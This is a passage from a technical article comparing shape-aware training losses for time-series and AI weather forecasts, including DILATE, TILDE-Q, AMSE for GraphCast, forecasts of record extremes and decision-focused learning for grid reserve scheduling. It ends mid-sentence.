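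DILATE trains on DTW and TDI, so some improvement in them is unsurprising. Le Guen and Thome therefore added two measures that DILATE does not train on and applied them to the recurrent network. A ramp score, which compares the slopes of the forecast and the actual series, improved by 14% on the artificial data, 6% on traffic and 1% on heartbeats. For timing, they located the abrupt changes in both series and measured the largest gap between a change in one and the nearest change in the other. This gap fell from 2.87 steps to 2.70 on the artificial data and by less than a tenth of a step on the other two datasets. By these measures, DILATE made changes somewhat sharper but barely improved their timing.

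### Later tests of DILATE

In 2021 Le Guen and Thome repeated the comparison with two larger models, Informer and N-Beats (a deep stack of fully connected layers). On the artificial data, DILATE improved Informer's ramp score from 4.3 to 2.4 but raised its scaled MSE from 10.4 to 11.8. DILATE helped most when N-Beats forecast transformer temperatures 96 hours ahead. The ramp score fell from 13.3 to 4.6 and MSE also fell by a fifth, although the largest gap between forecast and real changes grew from 5.7 steps to 6.4. On household electricity use, DILATE made very little difference to N-Beats.

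In *TILDE-Q*, a rival group (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trained a recurrent network on versions of the same three datasets and got less favourable results for DILATE. On heartbeats, training with DILATE gave four times the MSE and twice the DTW of training with MSE, although DILATE is meant to reduce DTW. On traffic, DILATE was also worse on MSE, DTW and TDI. It improved DTW only on the artificial data, from 3.51 to 3.40.

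Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise. When the forecast and outcome each have small random bumps at different time steps, DTW can find a closer match by pairing the bumps. The path then leaves the diagonal, and the timing term penalises the model even though its forecast was not mistimed. This weakness is plausible, and it would show up more in real data than in clean step changes.

But Lee and colleagues may not have tested DILATE itself, because their formula puts the timing penalty inside the search for the best alignment path. Le Guen and Thome found in 2019 that this variant was worse at timing, because the path then depends on both shape and timing errors. On the artificial data, two versions of it had TDIs of 17.8 and 19.6, against 14.8 for DILATE. The variants' shape scores were no worse, though, and Le Guen and Thome report consistent results on heartbeats and traffic. The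 choice of formula therefore doesn't obviously explain a doubled DTW, and the two sets of results still conflict.

### Several possible paths

A single sharp forecast can't show that a drop might come at any of several times. Le Guen and Thome therefore extended DILATE to a model called STRIPE++, which outputs a set of paths. It summarises the past in one list of numbers and adds two short codes, one that varies the shape of the forecast and one that varies its timing. In training, the model first learns to produce good individual paths, scored with DILATE. Two further networks then learn to generate codes that make the paths differ. Soft-DTW measures how much the paths differ in shape, and a form of the TDI measures how much they differ in timing. A quality term discourages variety that comes from bad forecasts.

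They tested it on artificial data with ten possible futures for each input. The table compares it with the same kind of generator without the second stage, and with DeepAR, an established probabilistic model. The first two columns give average DILATE distances, and lower values are better in all three columns.

| Model | From each forecast path to the nearest possible future | From each possible future to the nearest forecast path | CRPS (×1,000) |
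|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 33.5 | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Generator trained on DILATE | 14.2 | 33.9 | 62.2 |
| STRIPE++ | 15.0 | 17.9 | 48.6 |

The generator trained on DILATE alone produced realistic paths but missed many of the possible futures. The second stage nearly halved that shortfall in coverage with little loss of realism. The lower CRPS is more reassuring, because CRPS is a proper scoring rule that the model was not trained on.

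The second stage makes the paths varied, but it doesn't require 30% of them to show a drop when the drop has a 30% chance. On real electricity data, where only one future is known for each input, STRIPE++'s best path was about as close to the outcome as DeepAR's best (17.3 against 17.2), but its average path was much closer (24.1 against 59.8). These results support the realism of STRIPE++'s paths, but they don't show whether an operator could estimate probabilities from them.

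### Shape without alignment

Most of the newer losses avoid DTW, partly because it takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues also argue that a loss allowing unlimited stretching would give models no useful guidance, so their loss, TILDE-Q, tolerates other differences. It has three terms. The first is zero when the forecast is wrong by the same amount at every step. The second compares the strongest frequencies in the forecast and the actual series, and penalises the rest of the forecast's frequencies to reduce noise. The third compares the series' correlations at different lags. Across eight model designs and six datasets, TILDE-Q lowered average MSE by 2% to 9% compared with training on MSE.

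The term for constant errors applies a softmax to the errors in the window, turning them into positive shares that add up to one. If all the errors are equal, so are the shares. But shuffling the steps leaves this term unchanged, as it does MSE, and in the eight-step example the term still gives the slope a better score than the late drop. Only the frequency and correlation terms depend on order, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in time can still affect the frequency term.

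In 2025, Kudrat and colleagues proposed a patch-wise structural loss, which divides the window into short, overlapping patches. Each patch is half as long as the outcome's dominant period, up to a limit. Within each patch, the loss measures the correlation between forecast and outcome and compares the relative spread of their values and their average levels. The result is added to MSE. Across five models and seven datasets, training with the combined loss gave better results than training with MSE alone in 134 of 140 comparisons.

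Correlation within a patch still compares values at the same step. If one patch covers the whole eight-step example, the slope forecast has a correlation of 0.87 with the outcome, and the late-drop forecast has a correlation of 0.58. A spike forecast in the wrong place correlates negatively with the real one. This loss penalises forecasts with the wrong local pattern, but it makes no allowance for a change that comes slightly late.

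*DBLoss* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving average that gives recent steps more weight to split each series in the window into a slow trend and a remainder. The loss is a weighted combination of the absolute error of the trend and the squared error of the remainder. Because a moving average is linear, splitting the forecast and the actual series is the same as splitting the errors between them. A run of errors in the same direction therefore counts differently from errors that alternate, but a forecast that drops too late is still wrong at every step of the delay.

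With four models on eight datasets, DBLoss lowered the average MAE in all 32 combinations and the average MSE in 26. Part of the gain on MAE may come from using absolute error for the trend. On the solar power dataset, average MSE fell for one of the four models, stayed the same for another and rose for the other two.

Both 2025 papers (Kudrat et al. and Qiu et al.) report only MSE and MAE, so they can't show whether forecasts of sudden changes improved. In each paper's training curves, a model trained with the new loss had higher MSE on the training data and lower MSE on the test data. This usually indicates less overfitting, meaning that the model learned fewer chance details of the training data. Other ways of limiting overfitting might give a similar gain without scoring shape.

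Each paper also compares several losses and ranks its own first overall, so neither is an independent test. Qiu and colleagues trained DLinear, a simple linear model, with five losses, including FreDF, which scores frequencies. These are the average MSEs over four horizons:

| Training loss | Transformer temperature, hourly | Transformer temperature, every 15 minutes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
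| MSE | 0.470 | 0.356 | 0.418 |
| TILDE-Q | 0.418 | 0.359 | 0.431 |
| FreDF | 0.413 | 0.353 | 0.419 |
| Patch-wise structural | 0.417 | 0.351 | 0.419 |
| DBLoss | 0.409 | 0.351 | 0.417 |

All four alternatives cut the error on the hourly data by 11% to 13%, even though they define shape in very different ways. None changed the other two columns much, except that TILDE-Q made the traffic result worse. Such small differences are little help to a developer choosing between these losses, especially without DTW, timing scores or a measure of run-to-run variation.

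### Computing time, settings and loopholes

DTW needs a grid of H² cells for every forecast, so its computation grows with the square of the horizon. Going from 96 steps to 720 multiplies the work by 56. Le Guen and Thome wrote their own program to calculate the slopes of the loss. It ran about 20 times faster than the standard automatic method at 20 steps and up to 35 times faster at 100, but the work still grows with the square of the horizon. The patch-wise loss takes much less computation. In Kudrat and colleagues' tests, it added an average of 6 to 8 milliseconds to each training step, which is 10% more time for a large model and 55% more for DLinear.

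Each of these losses also has settings that MSE doesn't. Le Guen and Thome chose α separately for each dataset, 0.5 for the artificial data and heartbeats and 0.8 for traffic, so that DILATE's shape score came close to soft-DTW's. Kudrat and colleagues tuned the weight of their loss and the maximum patch length, but kept the other settings that each model's developers had chosen for MSE. Qiu and colleagues say there is no definitive way to choose the two settings of DBLoss, and that the best values vary between models. This tuning gives a new loss some advantage in a comparison with plain MSE. It also requires a criterion, and a developer who uses validation MSE is again choosing models by pointwise error.

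A model can lower a loss that measures shape without producing a useful forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that output will fall from 1 to 0 halfway through the next hour and stay there. With α = 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 for the second half hour has an expected DILATE score of 3.15, while a forecast that stays at 1 for 59 minutes and falls to 0 in the last minute scores 1.06. If the drop comes, DTW matches that final minute to the whole half hour, and if it doesn't, only one minute is wrong. The second forecast scores well in both cases, but it would mislead an operator in either. Lee and colleagues report that trained models do exploit DTW's flexible alignment of values within a window, and show an example from Informer.

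A developer can close this loophole by changing the timing penalty. Le Guen and Thome note that the formula accepts any table of penalties for pairing step h with step j, including one that penalises late forecasts more heavily than early ones. That option would suit battery scheduling. For solar ramps, the penalty could be zero for timing errors of up to three minutes and steep beyond that. The developer would first have to ask the control room how late a warning can be and still leave time to start another engine.

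## Evidence from AI weather forecasting

Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of how a loss affects a model. Many groups have trained large networks on ERA5, a set of global maps of the atmosphere from 1979 onwards that ECMWF reconstructs by combining old observations with a physical model. At least two of these groups have changed the loss while keeping the network and data the same.

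A position error on these maps corresponds to a timing error in a series. If a cold front moves at 40 km/h and a forecast puts it 80 km too far back, the front will reach each town two hours earlier than forecast. The double penalty for a mistimed spike also applies to a misplaced storm.

### Why GraphCast's maps grow smoother

GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes in two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. In the version that most researchers test, each step produces about 86 million numbers, covering wind, temperature, humidity and other variables on a grid with points about 28 km apart. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own predictions as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its developers trained it on a weighted mean squared error, first over single steps and then over runs of up to 12 steps,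 or three days.

MSE rewards forecasts that scale their departures from average in proportion to their correlation with the outcome, and on a weather map this applies separately to patterns of each size. After five days, a pressure system 5,000 km across is still fairly predictable and keeps most of its strength in the forecast, while a band of rain 200 km across is not and fades. As the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) increases, larger and larger patterns become unpredictable and fade.

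Meteorologists measure this loss of detail with a power spectrum. They write the map as a sum of waves of different lengths and add up the squared amplitudes of the waves at each length. The wavenumber, k, is the number of waves that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about 40,000/k km. A forecast with less power than the real atmosphere at some wavelength is too smooth at that scale. Meteorologists also measure coherence, the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones.

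In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment department tracked amplitude and coherence while training a coarser version of GraphCast on MSE. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the network quickly reduced the amplitude to match the coherence, smoothing out fine detail it had not yet learned to forecast. Both then rose together as the network slowly learned to predict those waves.

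If effective resolution is defined as the wavelength at which a forecast has lost a quarter of its power, GraphCast's was 1,250 km for five-day forecasts, about 45 times the grid spacing. Its forecasts still contain useful information about smaller patterns. If amplitude matches coherence, waves that have lost a quarter of their power still have a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with the real ones.

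### Separating amplitude from position

Let P be the power of the forecast (f) or the outcome (y) at one wavenumber, and C the coherence. The squared error of the whole map is then

$$\text{MSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_y}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_fP_y}\,(1-C)\Big]$$

The first term measures the error in amplitude, and the second measures how badly the waves line up. But the second term also contains the forecast's own amplitude, so a model can reduce the penalty for misplaced waves by making them weaker. Subich and colleagues remove this incentive in their adjusted loss, AMSE:

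$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_y}\big)^2+2\max(P_f,P_y)\,(1-C)\Big]$$

Weakening the forecast below the true amplitude now leaves the position term unchanged and increases the amplitude term. Suppose the true amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.5:

| Forecast amplitude | Amplitude term | Position term in MSE | MSE | Position term in AMSE | AMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
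| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| 1.25 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.63 |

MSE is lowest when the forecast has C times the true amplitude, where C is the coherence, between 0 and 1. Here the coherence is 0.5, so MSE is lowest at half the true amplitude. AMSE is lowest at the full amplitude in every case.

Unlike DILATE, AMSE penalises displacement no less than MSE does. It only removes the benefit of weakening the forecast. If a model cannot predict where the small waves will be, AMSE still rewards giving them full strength, so some of the detail on the map will be plausible but invented.

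Giving forecast waves their true amplitude raises the ordinary mean squared error (MSE). At coherence C, the MSE is 2/(1 + C) times its lowest possible value, an increase of about 5% at a coherence of 0.9, 33% at 0.5 and 100% at zero. The increase over the whole map can be small because most of the atmosphere's power is in large, predictable patterns.

The loss also depends on the fact that, in the atmosphere, a realistic but partly wrong forecast of patterns 2,000 km across would barely change the total power at 100 km. A model can therefore aim for the right amount of fine detail without predicting where it goes. A solar farm's output is less regular, with almost no rapid variation on a clear afternoon and a lot under broken cloud. Rain is difficult even within weather forecasting because it is local and never negative, and AMSE made short-range rain forecasts worse.

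### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues continued training the published GraphCast model with AMSE on data from 2016 to 2021, starting with single-step forecasts and working up to three-day forecasts. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They tested the resulting model on data from 2022.

The effective resolution of GraphCast's five-day forecasts improved from 1,250 km to 160 km after retraining, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model has lost a quarter of its power. The retrained model never lost power in this way, so the second is the scale below which its long forecasts have more power than the real atmosphere, and therefore too much detail. A version retrained only on single steps had this excess below about 450 km and was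 less accurate in longer forecasts.

The improvement was clearest in storms. Both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original model's forecast of its strength was far too weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the original model underestimated wind speeds, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model stayed about as close to observed strength as the maps used to start its forecasts. Both models had the same errors in storm position.

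To check that the extra training alone wasn't responsible, they repeated it with plain MSE and with MAE. Both models' forecasts remained too smooth at fine scales. MAE restored some detail between 1,250 and 250 km but could not do much more, because the median of many slightly different futures is about as smooth as their mean. In the earlier solar example, MAE favoured a sharp forecast because output had only two possible values.

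Ordinary accuracy is harder to judge. The only error figures are for groups of nine forecasts that start 12 hours apart and predict the same moment. The error of the group average barely changed, but averaging nine forecasts smooths them anyway, which hides most of the cost to a single forecast. The CRPS of these groups, five days ahead, was as follows (lower is better):

| Model | Pressure pattern at 5.5 km (geopotential) | Temperature at 1.5 km | Humidity at 3 km | East–west wind at 1.5 km |
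|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, MSE | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, MAE | 80.6 | 0.654 | **0.499** | **1.313** |
| More training, AMSE | **80.5** | **0.653** | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Extra training with MSE also produced more than half of AMSE's gain on the first two variables. Across all variables and lead times in this comparison, MAE had the best score in eight of 12 cases and AMSE in the other four. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AMSE restores fine detail, but only weak evidence that it improves probabilistic forecasts more than switching to MAE would.

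### FastNet and the price of detail

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, tried the same loss on a coarser model from Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, with grid points about 100 km apart. They added extra weights for each variable and for small waves, and used the loss in a final stage after ordinary training. The root mean squared error of single forecasts rose by only a few percent, as expected if most of the error came from waves with high coherence. The model kept far more power at small scales and gave more accurate peak winds for Hurricane Ian at lead times up to about five days, although it still underestimated the fall in pressure at the storm's centre.

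Some of FastNet's faults did not come from squared error. Its maps had a faint honeycomb pattern that matched the internal mesh the network uses for its calculations, and AMSE did not remove it. Training the model to match the slopes of each field as well as its values removed the pattern but raised the ordinary error. In a five-day forecast of Storm Ciarán, this model put the storm's centre too far west, and a sharp storm in the wrong place incurs the double penalty. When Dunstan and colleagues combined their changes in one model, its error was very similar to that of the model trained on MSE alone.

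They also found that MSE weakens forecast winds when the direction is uncertain. Weather models usually represent wind as an east–west and a north–south component, and training scores each separately. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the south-west or the north-west, the north–south components cancel, and the average is a 14 m/s wind from the west, 29% slower than either possible wind. Scoring speed and direction separately instead of the two components, with extra weight on speed, brought forecast speeds closer to the real ones. The very highest winds were still too weak, and forecasts of the direction of strong winds became slightly worse.

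### How the penalty depends on scale

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, derive a formula for how the penalty for misplacing a pattern depends on its size. They treat the pattern as a wave of amplitude A and wavenumber k, and shift it by an angle Δ around the globe. Averaged over a full wave, the squared error is

$$A^2\big[1-\cos(k\Delta)\big]\approx\tfrac12A^2k^2\Delta^2$$

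Under the approximation, which holds for small shifts, the penalty grows with the square of the wavenumber. Their example is a position error of 50 km. They say the penalty is 1,600 times as large, or (200/5)², for a storm system with wavenumber 200 as for a planetary wave with wavenumber 5. But 50 km is a quarter of the storm system's wavelength, which is too large a shift for the approximation. The exact formula gives a ratio of about 1,300.

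The ratio also assumes that both waves have the same amplitude. In the spectrum that Garg and colleagues describe, power falls by a factor of about 10,000 between wavenumbers 5 and 200, so the misplaced planetary wave would add about eight times as much to the loss as the shorter wave. The 1,300-fold difference holds only when each wave's error is measured relative to its own power. That is still the relevant comparison for smoothing, because it determines whether weakening a wave lowers the error.

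The formula also gives a stricter limit than the preprint by Garg and colleagues, which says that omitting a pattern becomes the better choice when its position is uncertain by about half a wavelength. Omitting a wave gives a loss of A²/2, and a displaced wave gives a larger loss once it is more than a sixth of a wavelength out of place. At half a wavelength, the displaced wave's loss is four times the loss from omitting it. A sixth of a wavelength is about 33 km for the storm system and 1,300 km for the planetary wave.

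Real forecasts show the expected loss of fine detail. Garg and colleagues ran ten published AI models from 30 starting dates. By day 5, the typical model trained on MSE had lost half its power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 at about 1,300 km. If position errors follow a bell curve and are the only cause, a typical error of just 66 km would produce the day 5 loss.

### Forecasts that keep several futures

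The other remedy for smoothing is to train the model to produce an ensemble of forecasts instead of a single one. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS adds random noise inside the network so that each run gives a different forecast. ECMWF trained it on a form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which doesn't reward the ensemble members for all predicting the mean.

Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model. In training, its developers add noise to a real future weather map and teach the network to remove it. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the current weather. The training loss is also MSE. At first the best answer is a blurred average, but each step leaves a clearer map that is compatible with fewer futures, until the process ends with one detailed future. Starting again from new noise gives another. Squared error alone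 therefore doesn't make a model's output smooth, and the blurring in GraphCast comes from using it to predict the weather in one step.

Garg and colleagues tested ten models, including successors of both kinds. For each model, they averaged the gap between forecast and real power over many wavelengths, on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to a factor, the typical error in five-day wind forecasts was between 2.5 and 21 for the seven models trained on MSE, and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the other three (the CRPS-trained AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, and the diffusion model Atlas).

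These models also differ in design, data and training, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the causes. ECMWF's AIFS and AIFS-ENS come closest to a controlled comparison because they have the same type of network, about the same number of parameters and similar training data. The factor was 6.5 for AIFS, which was trained on MSE, and 1.3 for AIFS-ENS.

Realistic power at each scale doesn't guarantee a realistic atmosphere. Winds in AIFS-ENS converged and diverged far too much, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the injected noise. A CRPS computed at each grid point would not penalise this directly. Atlas had too much fine detail, and the physical balance between its wind and pressure fields deteriorated by day 15.

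### Record-breaking weather

Extremes matter most to forecast users, but models have few examples of them to learn from. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other AI models on events that broke local records for heat, cold or wind set between 1979 and 2017. The AI models did worse than HRES, ECMWF's detailed physical forecast. They predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that AI models have a built-in difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

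The squared error target could produce some of this even with plenty of data. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's high will be 41°C with 20% probability and 36°C otherwise. The mean is 37°C, so a perfect forecast of the mean does not predict a record. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES on records in 2022 and found this pattern. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's errors were mostly false alarms.

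The ranking depended on how Biegert and colleagues scored the forecasts. HRES tended to win when they counted only record-breaking events, while the AI models generally won on scores that also penalise false alarms. Scoring only record days rewards a forecaster for predicting 41°C every day. But one of the scores that includes false alarms, a squared error that counts only values beyond the record, penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss, which favours cautious forecasts. They conclude that the models differ mainly in how well their forecast values are calibrated, and less in how well they distinguish record days from other days.

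Smoothing doesn't fully explain why HRES wins on record days, however. Let m be a perfect forecast of the mean and X a single realistic future drawn from the true distribution, using the same information. On days with a given outcome y, their squared errors satisfy

$$E\big[(X-y)^2\mid y\big]=E\big[(m-y)^2\mid y\big]+E\big[\text{Var}(X)\mid y\big]$$

where Var(X) is the variance of the futures still possible when the forecast was made. It is never negative, so the realistic forecast does no better than the mean on average, even on record days. If HRES does better, then it must have more information or a tendency towards extremes, or the AI models must fall short of the true mean. Too few training examples could cause such a shortfall.

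Probability forecasts make it easier to separate these causes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. One was a GenCast-type diffusion model, and the other was Google's WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS. The table gives results for records three days ahead, except in the last column, which covers lead times up to five days. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

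| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physical ensemble | Observed records per record forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical, statistically corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Diffusion model | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles predicted record heat about as often as it occurred. They also learned from only a few decades of weather, so scarce examples do not by themselves prevent AI models from forecasting record heat. The ensembles' results are the best evidence that much of the earlier shortfall came from forecasting a mean. The physical ensemble predicted too few records, mainly because its members were too similar and too cool.

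The test is limited to one variable in one year, and its records are local to a given month and time of day, so a model may have seen hotter air elsewhere or in another month. Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had a much lower error on record days than the mean of the physical ensemble, which they explain by saying that a single run does not shrink towards the mean. By the equation above, that alone would raise HRES's error, so the ensemble's cool forecasts are a more likely cause.

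Cold extremes may be harder to forecast than hot ones. Garg and colleagues studied forecasts of four heatwaves and cold spells. For each extra standard deviation of departure from normal, the error five days ahead grew by up to 0.28 standard deviations in the heatwaves and by 0.34 to 0.56 in the cold spells. FourCastNet 3, which keeps nearly all its fine detail, was among the worst models on the cold spells. Garg and colleagues attribute the errors to the training loss and to sparse data on cold outbreaks.

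But grouping cases by what was observed produces such errors even in a perfect forecast, as with the floods on the Pitten River. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the ideal forecast has a correlation of r with the outcome, its error grows by 1 − r² per standard deviation. An ideal forecast would produce the figure of 0.28 if its correlation were 0.85, and 0.56 if it were 0.66. In these cases, a single realistic future has the same average error as the mean forecast, so the measure can't detect smoothing. Cold spells may simply be less predictable. Checking whether ensembles predict record cold as often as it occurs would help to distinguish that from a lack of training examples.

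## When equal errors lead to unequal decisions

A grid operator who sees a forecast of falling output has to decide whether to start a reserve engine. Two forecasts with the same mean squared error can lead the operator to different decisions, with very different costs.

### One drop, two operating rules

In the same 20-step window, output is at 1 for ten steps and at 0 for the next ten. Running the reserve costs 1 per step, and each step after the drop without the reserve costs 10. The operator runs the reserve whenever the forecast is below a threshold. With perfect foresight, they would run it only for the last ten steps, at a total cost of 10.

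| Forecast | MSE | Cost with threshold 0.4 | Cost with threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full drop, five steps late | 0.25 | 55 | 55 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 20 |
| 29% of the drop, on time | 0.25 | 100 | 10 |
| Full drop, two steps late | 0.10 | 28 | 28 |
| Straight slope | 0.08 | 28 | 15 |

Of the three forecasts with an MSE of 0.25, the late drop costs the least when the threshold is 0.4, because the other two never fall low enough to start the reserve. When the threshold is 0.75, the late drop costs the most, and the weakened drop costs no more than perfect foresight.

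A sharper shape isn't always better either. DILATE scores a late full drop better than a weakened one, but for an operator with the higher threshold, the late drop would cost 55 and the weakened drop 10. Under either rule, even the slope costs no more than the drop two steps late.

### When the mean is enough

The threshold for running the reserve follows from the costs. If output has a probability p of being 0, running the reserve costs 1 and leaving it off costs 10p on average, so the operator should run it when p exceeds 0.1. If output can only be 0 or 1, its mean is 1 − p, so the operator should run the reserve when the forecast mean is below 0.9. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for a closer link between evaluating forecasts and making decisions, and uses a problem of this type with two states and two actions.

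The mean is enough here because the cost of each action is linear in the outcome. If action a costs α plus β times the outcome Y, its expected cost is

$$E[\alpha_a+\beta_aY]=\alpha_a+\beta_a\,E[Y]$$

Only the mean of Y appears on the right-hand side, so two forecasters who agree on the mean will recommend the same action, even if their forecasts differ in every other way. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) applies this to problems with many unknown costs, such as choosing a route when the travel time on every road is uncertain. The result holds for any limits on the decision that the decision-maker knows in advance.

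MSE can therefore be the right training loss even when its best forecast looks unrealistic. In the earlier example, where output is certain to fall at one of seven equally likely steps, the forecast with the lowest MSE is a ramp. An operator who applies the 0.9 threshold to the ramp runs the reserve throughout and pays 7. Acting on a forecast of a full drop at step 4, which scores better than the ramp on both MAE and DILATE, costs 12.6 on average. Acting on a single realistic path drawn at random costs an average of 15.4, compared with 4 under perfect foresight.

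The ramp only works this well with the right threshold. An operator who waits for it to fall below 0.4 pays 17.3 on average.

### Thresholds, batteries and timing

Now suppose the operator chooses how much reserve to buy, at 1 per MW, and each MW of shortage costs 10. The cost is no longer linear in output, because it rises only once the shortfall exceeds the reserve. If output will certainly be 0.7 MW instead of the usual 1 MW, the operator should buy 0.3 MW. If output has a 30% chance of falling to 0 and otherwise stays at 1 MW, the mean is still 0.7 MW, but the operator should buy a full 1 MW. Buying only 0.3 MW in the second case would cost 2.4 on average, compared with 1 for the full reserve.

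This operator needs the 10% quantile of output, which is 0.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. A developer can train a model to predict this quantile by minimizing the weighted absolute error described earlier, so a better forecast for this decision doesn't require a complicated loss.

A battery makes the order of events matter. Suppose it can replace the farm's output for one step before it runs out. If a cloud will darken exactly one step, equally likely to be any of the seven, the battery is enough and the operator needs no reserve. If instead there is a one-in-seven chance that all seven steps will be dark and a six-in-seven chance that none will, the best plan is to run the reserve for six steps. Every step has the same mean and the same probability of darkness in both cases, so the operator can distinguish them only with a forecast of whole paths.

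Starting too early and starting too late also have different costs. In the original reserve problem, each unnecessary early step costs 1, while each step of delay adds 9 (the shortage cost of 10 minus the 1 saved on the reserve). It is therefore best to start at the first step where the chance that output has already fallen exceeds 10%. In the seven-step example, the mean and median time of the drop are both step 4, but by then that chance is 57%.

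### Forecast errors and trading profits

Economists noticed long before the current neural networks that a more accurate forecast is not always more valuable. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on root mean squared error and MAE. They measured the profits that forecasts could earn and found that these were only very weakly related to those error statistics.

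*Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) reports that, for forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills, profit had no significant correlation with root mean squared error, and the correlation often had the wrong sign. Profit did correlate significantly with how often a forecast got the direction of movement right.

Suppose a trader buys when the forecast is a rise and sells when it is a fall, and the price then rises by 1. A forecast of a rise of 3 makes money despite its squared error of 4, while a forecast of a fall of 0.1 loses money with a squared error of 1.21. The forecast with the smaller error leads to the loss because the trade depends only on whether the predicted change is above or below zero.

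Forecasts that get the direction right equally often can also differ in value. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading in a single futures contract, using artificial forecasts with a set probability of getting each day's direction right. Using 1988 prices, they calculated the guaranteed sum that a trader would value as much as the risky profit. For a trader almost indifferent to risk, forecasts that were right 60% of the time were worth about $2,500 for corn and $18,800 for soybeans. At 50%, both lost more than $6,000.

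They also point out that profit can depend more on when a forecast is right than on how often, because prices move much more at some times than at others. A forecaster who is right on most quiet days but wrong on the few days with large jumps can lose money. Average directional accuracy hides those failures much as average squared error does.

### Training on the cost of the decision

If a developer knows which decision a forecast will serve, they can train on its cost. This is decision-focused learning. Its usual loss is regret, the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of on perfect knowledge. In the notation of Elmachtoub and Grigas, c is the list of true costs, ĉ the forecast of them, and w*(ĉ) the best decision if the forecast were correct:

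$$\text{Regret}=c^{\top}w^*(\hat c)-c^{\top}w^*(c)$$

In the reserve example, with the threshold rule in place of w*, regret is the cost in the table minus 10. The weakened drop has a regret of 90 under the lower threshold and zero under the higher one.

Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trained a network on the cost of scheduling power generation. The network forecasts demand for each of the next 24 hours, and an optimisation program finds the schedule with the lowest expected cost under that forecast. The training program then calculates what the schedule would have cost given the demand that occurred. To improve the network, it needs the slope of that cost L with respect to the network's parameters θ, which it obtains through the schedule z*:

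$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}\,\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is how the cost responds to a small change in the schedule, and the second is how the schedule responds to a small change in the parameters. Donti and colleagues obtain the second by differentiating the equations that the best schedule must satisfy. This works only if the schedule shifts smoothly with the forecast. An on/off reserve decision does not, because a small change in the forecast usually leaves it the same.

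They trained the networks on seven years of real grid data and tested them on the following 1.75 years. The penalty was 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, plus a smaller penalty on the squared mismatch, and there was a limit on how fast generation could change. Over ten runs, the network trained on this cost had a 38.6% lower cost than one trained on squared error, although the latter had the lowest root mean squared error. Reweighting the squared error by cost closed much of the gap, but its results were extremely variable, and the network trained on the cost itself still had an 8.6% lower cost.

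Some of this gain may come from correcting a poor model of uncertainty. The scheduler modeled forecast errors as a bell curve with a fixed variance, which Donti and colleagues knew to be wrong. Without the squared penalty and the limit on changes, the best schedule would be the 99% quantile of demand, so errors in the assumed spread make the schedule much worse. A network trained to predict that quantile might have captured part of the gain, but they did not test one.

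The second test on real data meets the linear-cost condition. A battery operator buys and sells electricity at uncertain prices, and the expected cost of a plan depends only on the mean price in each hour. Decision-focused training gave better average results in all four settings, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Its results did vary less between runs, which matters to an operator worried about price spikes.

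### A smoother stand-in for regret

For decisions that change in jumps, Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss called SPO+, which is never smaller than regret and has a usable slope. For one step of the reserve problem, let c be the cost of running the reserve minus the cost of leaving it off. It is −9 if output has fallen and 1 if it hasn't, and the operator runs the reserve when the forecast ĉ is negative. SPO+ is then

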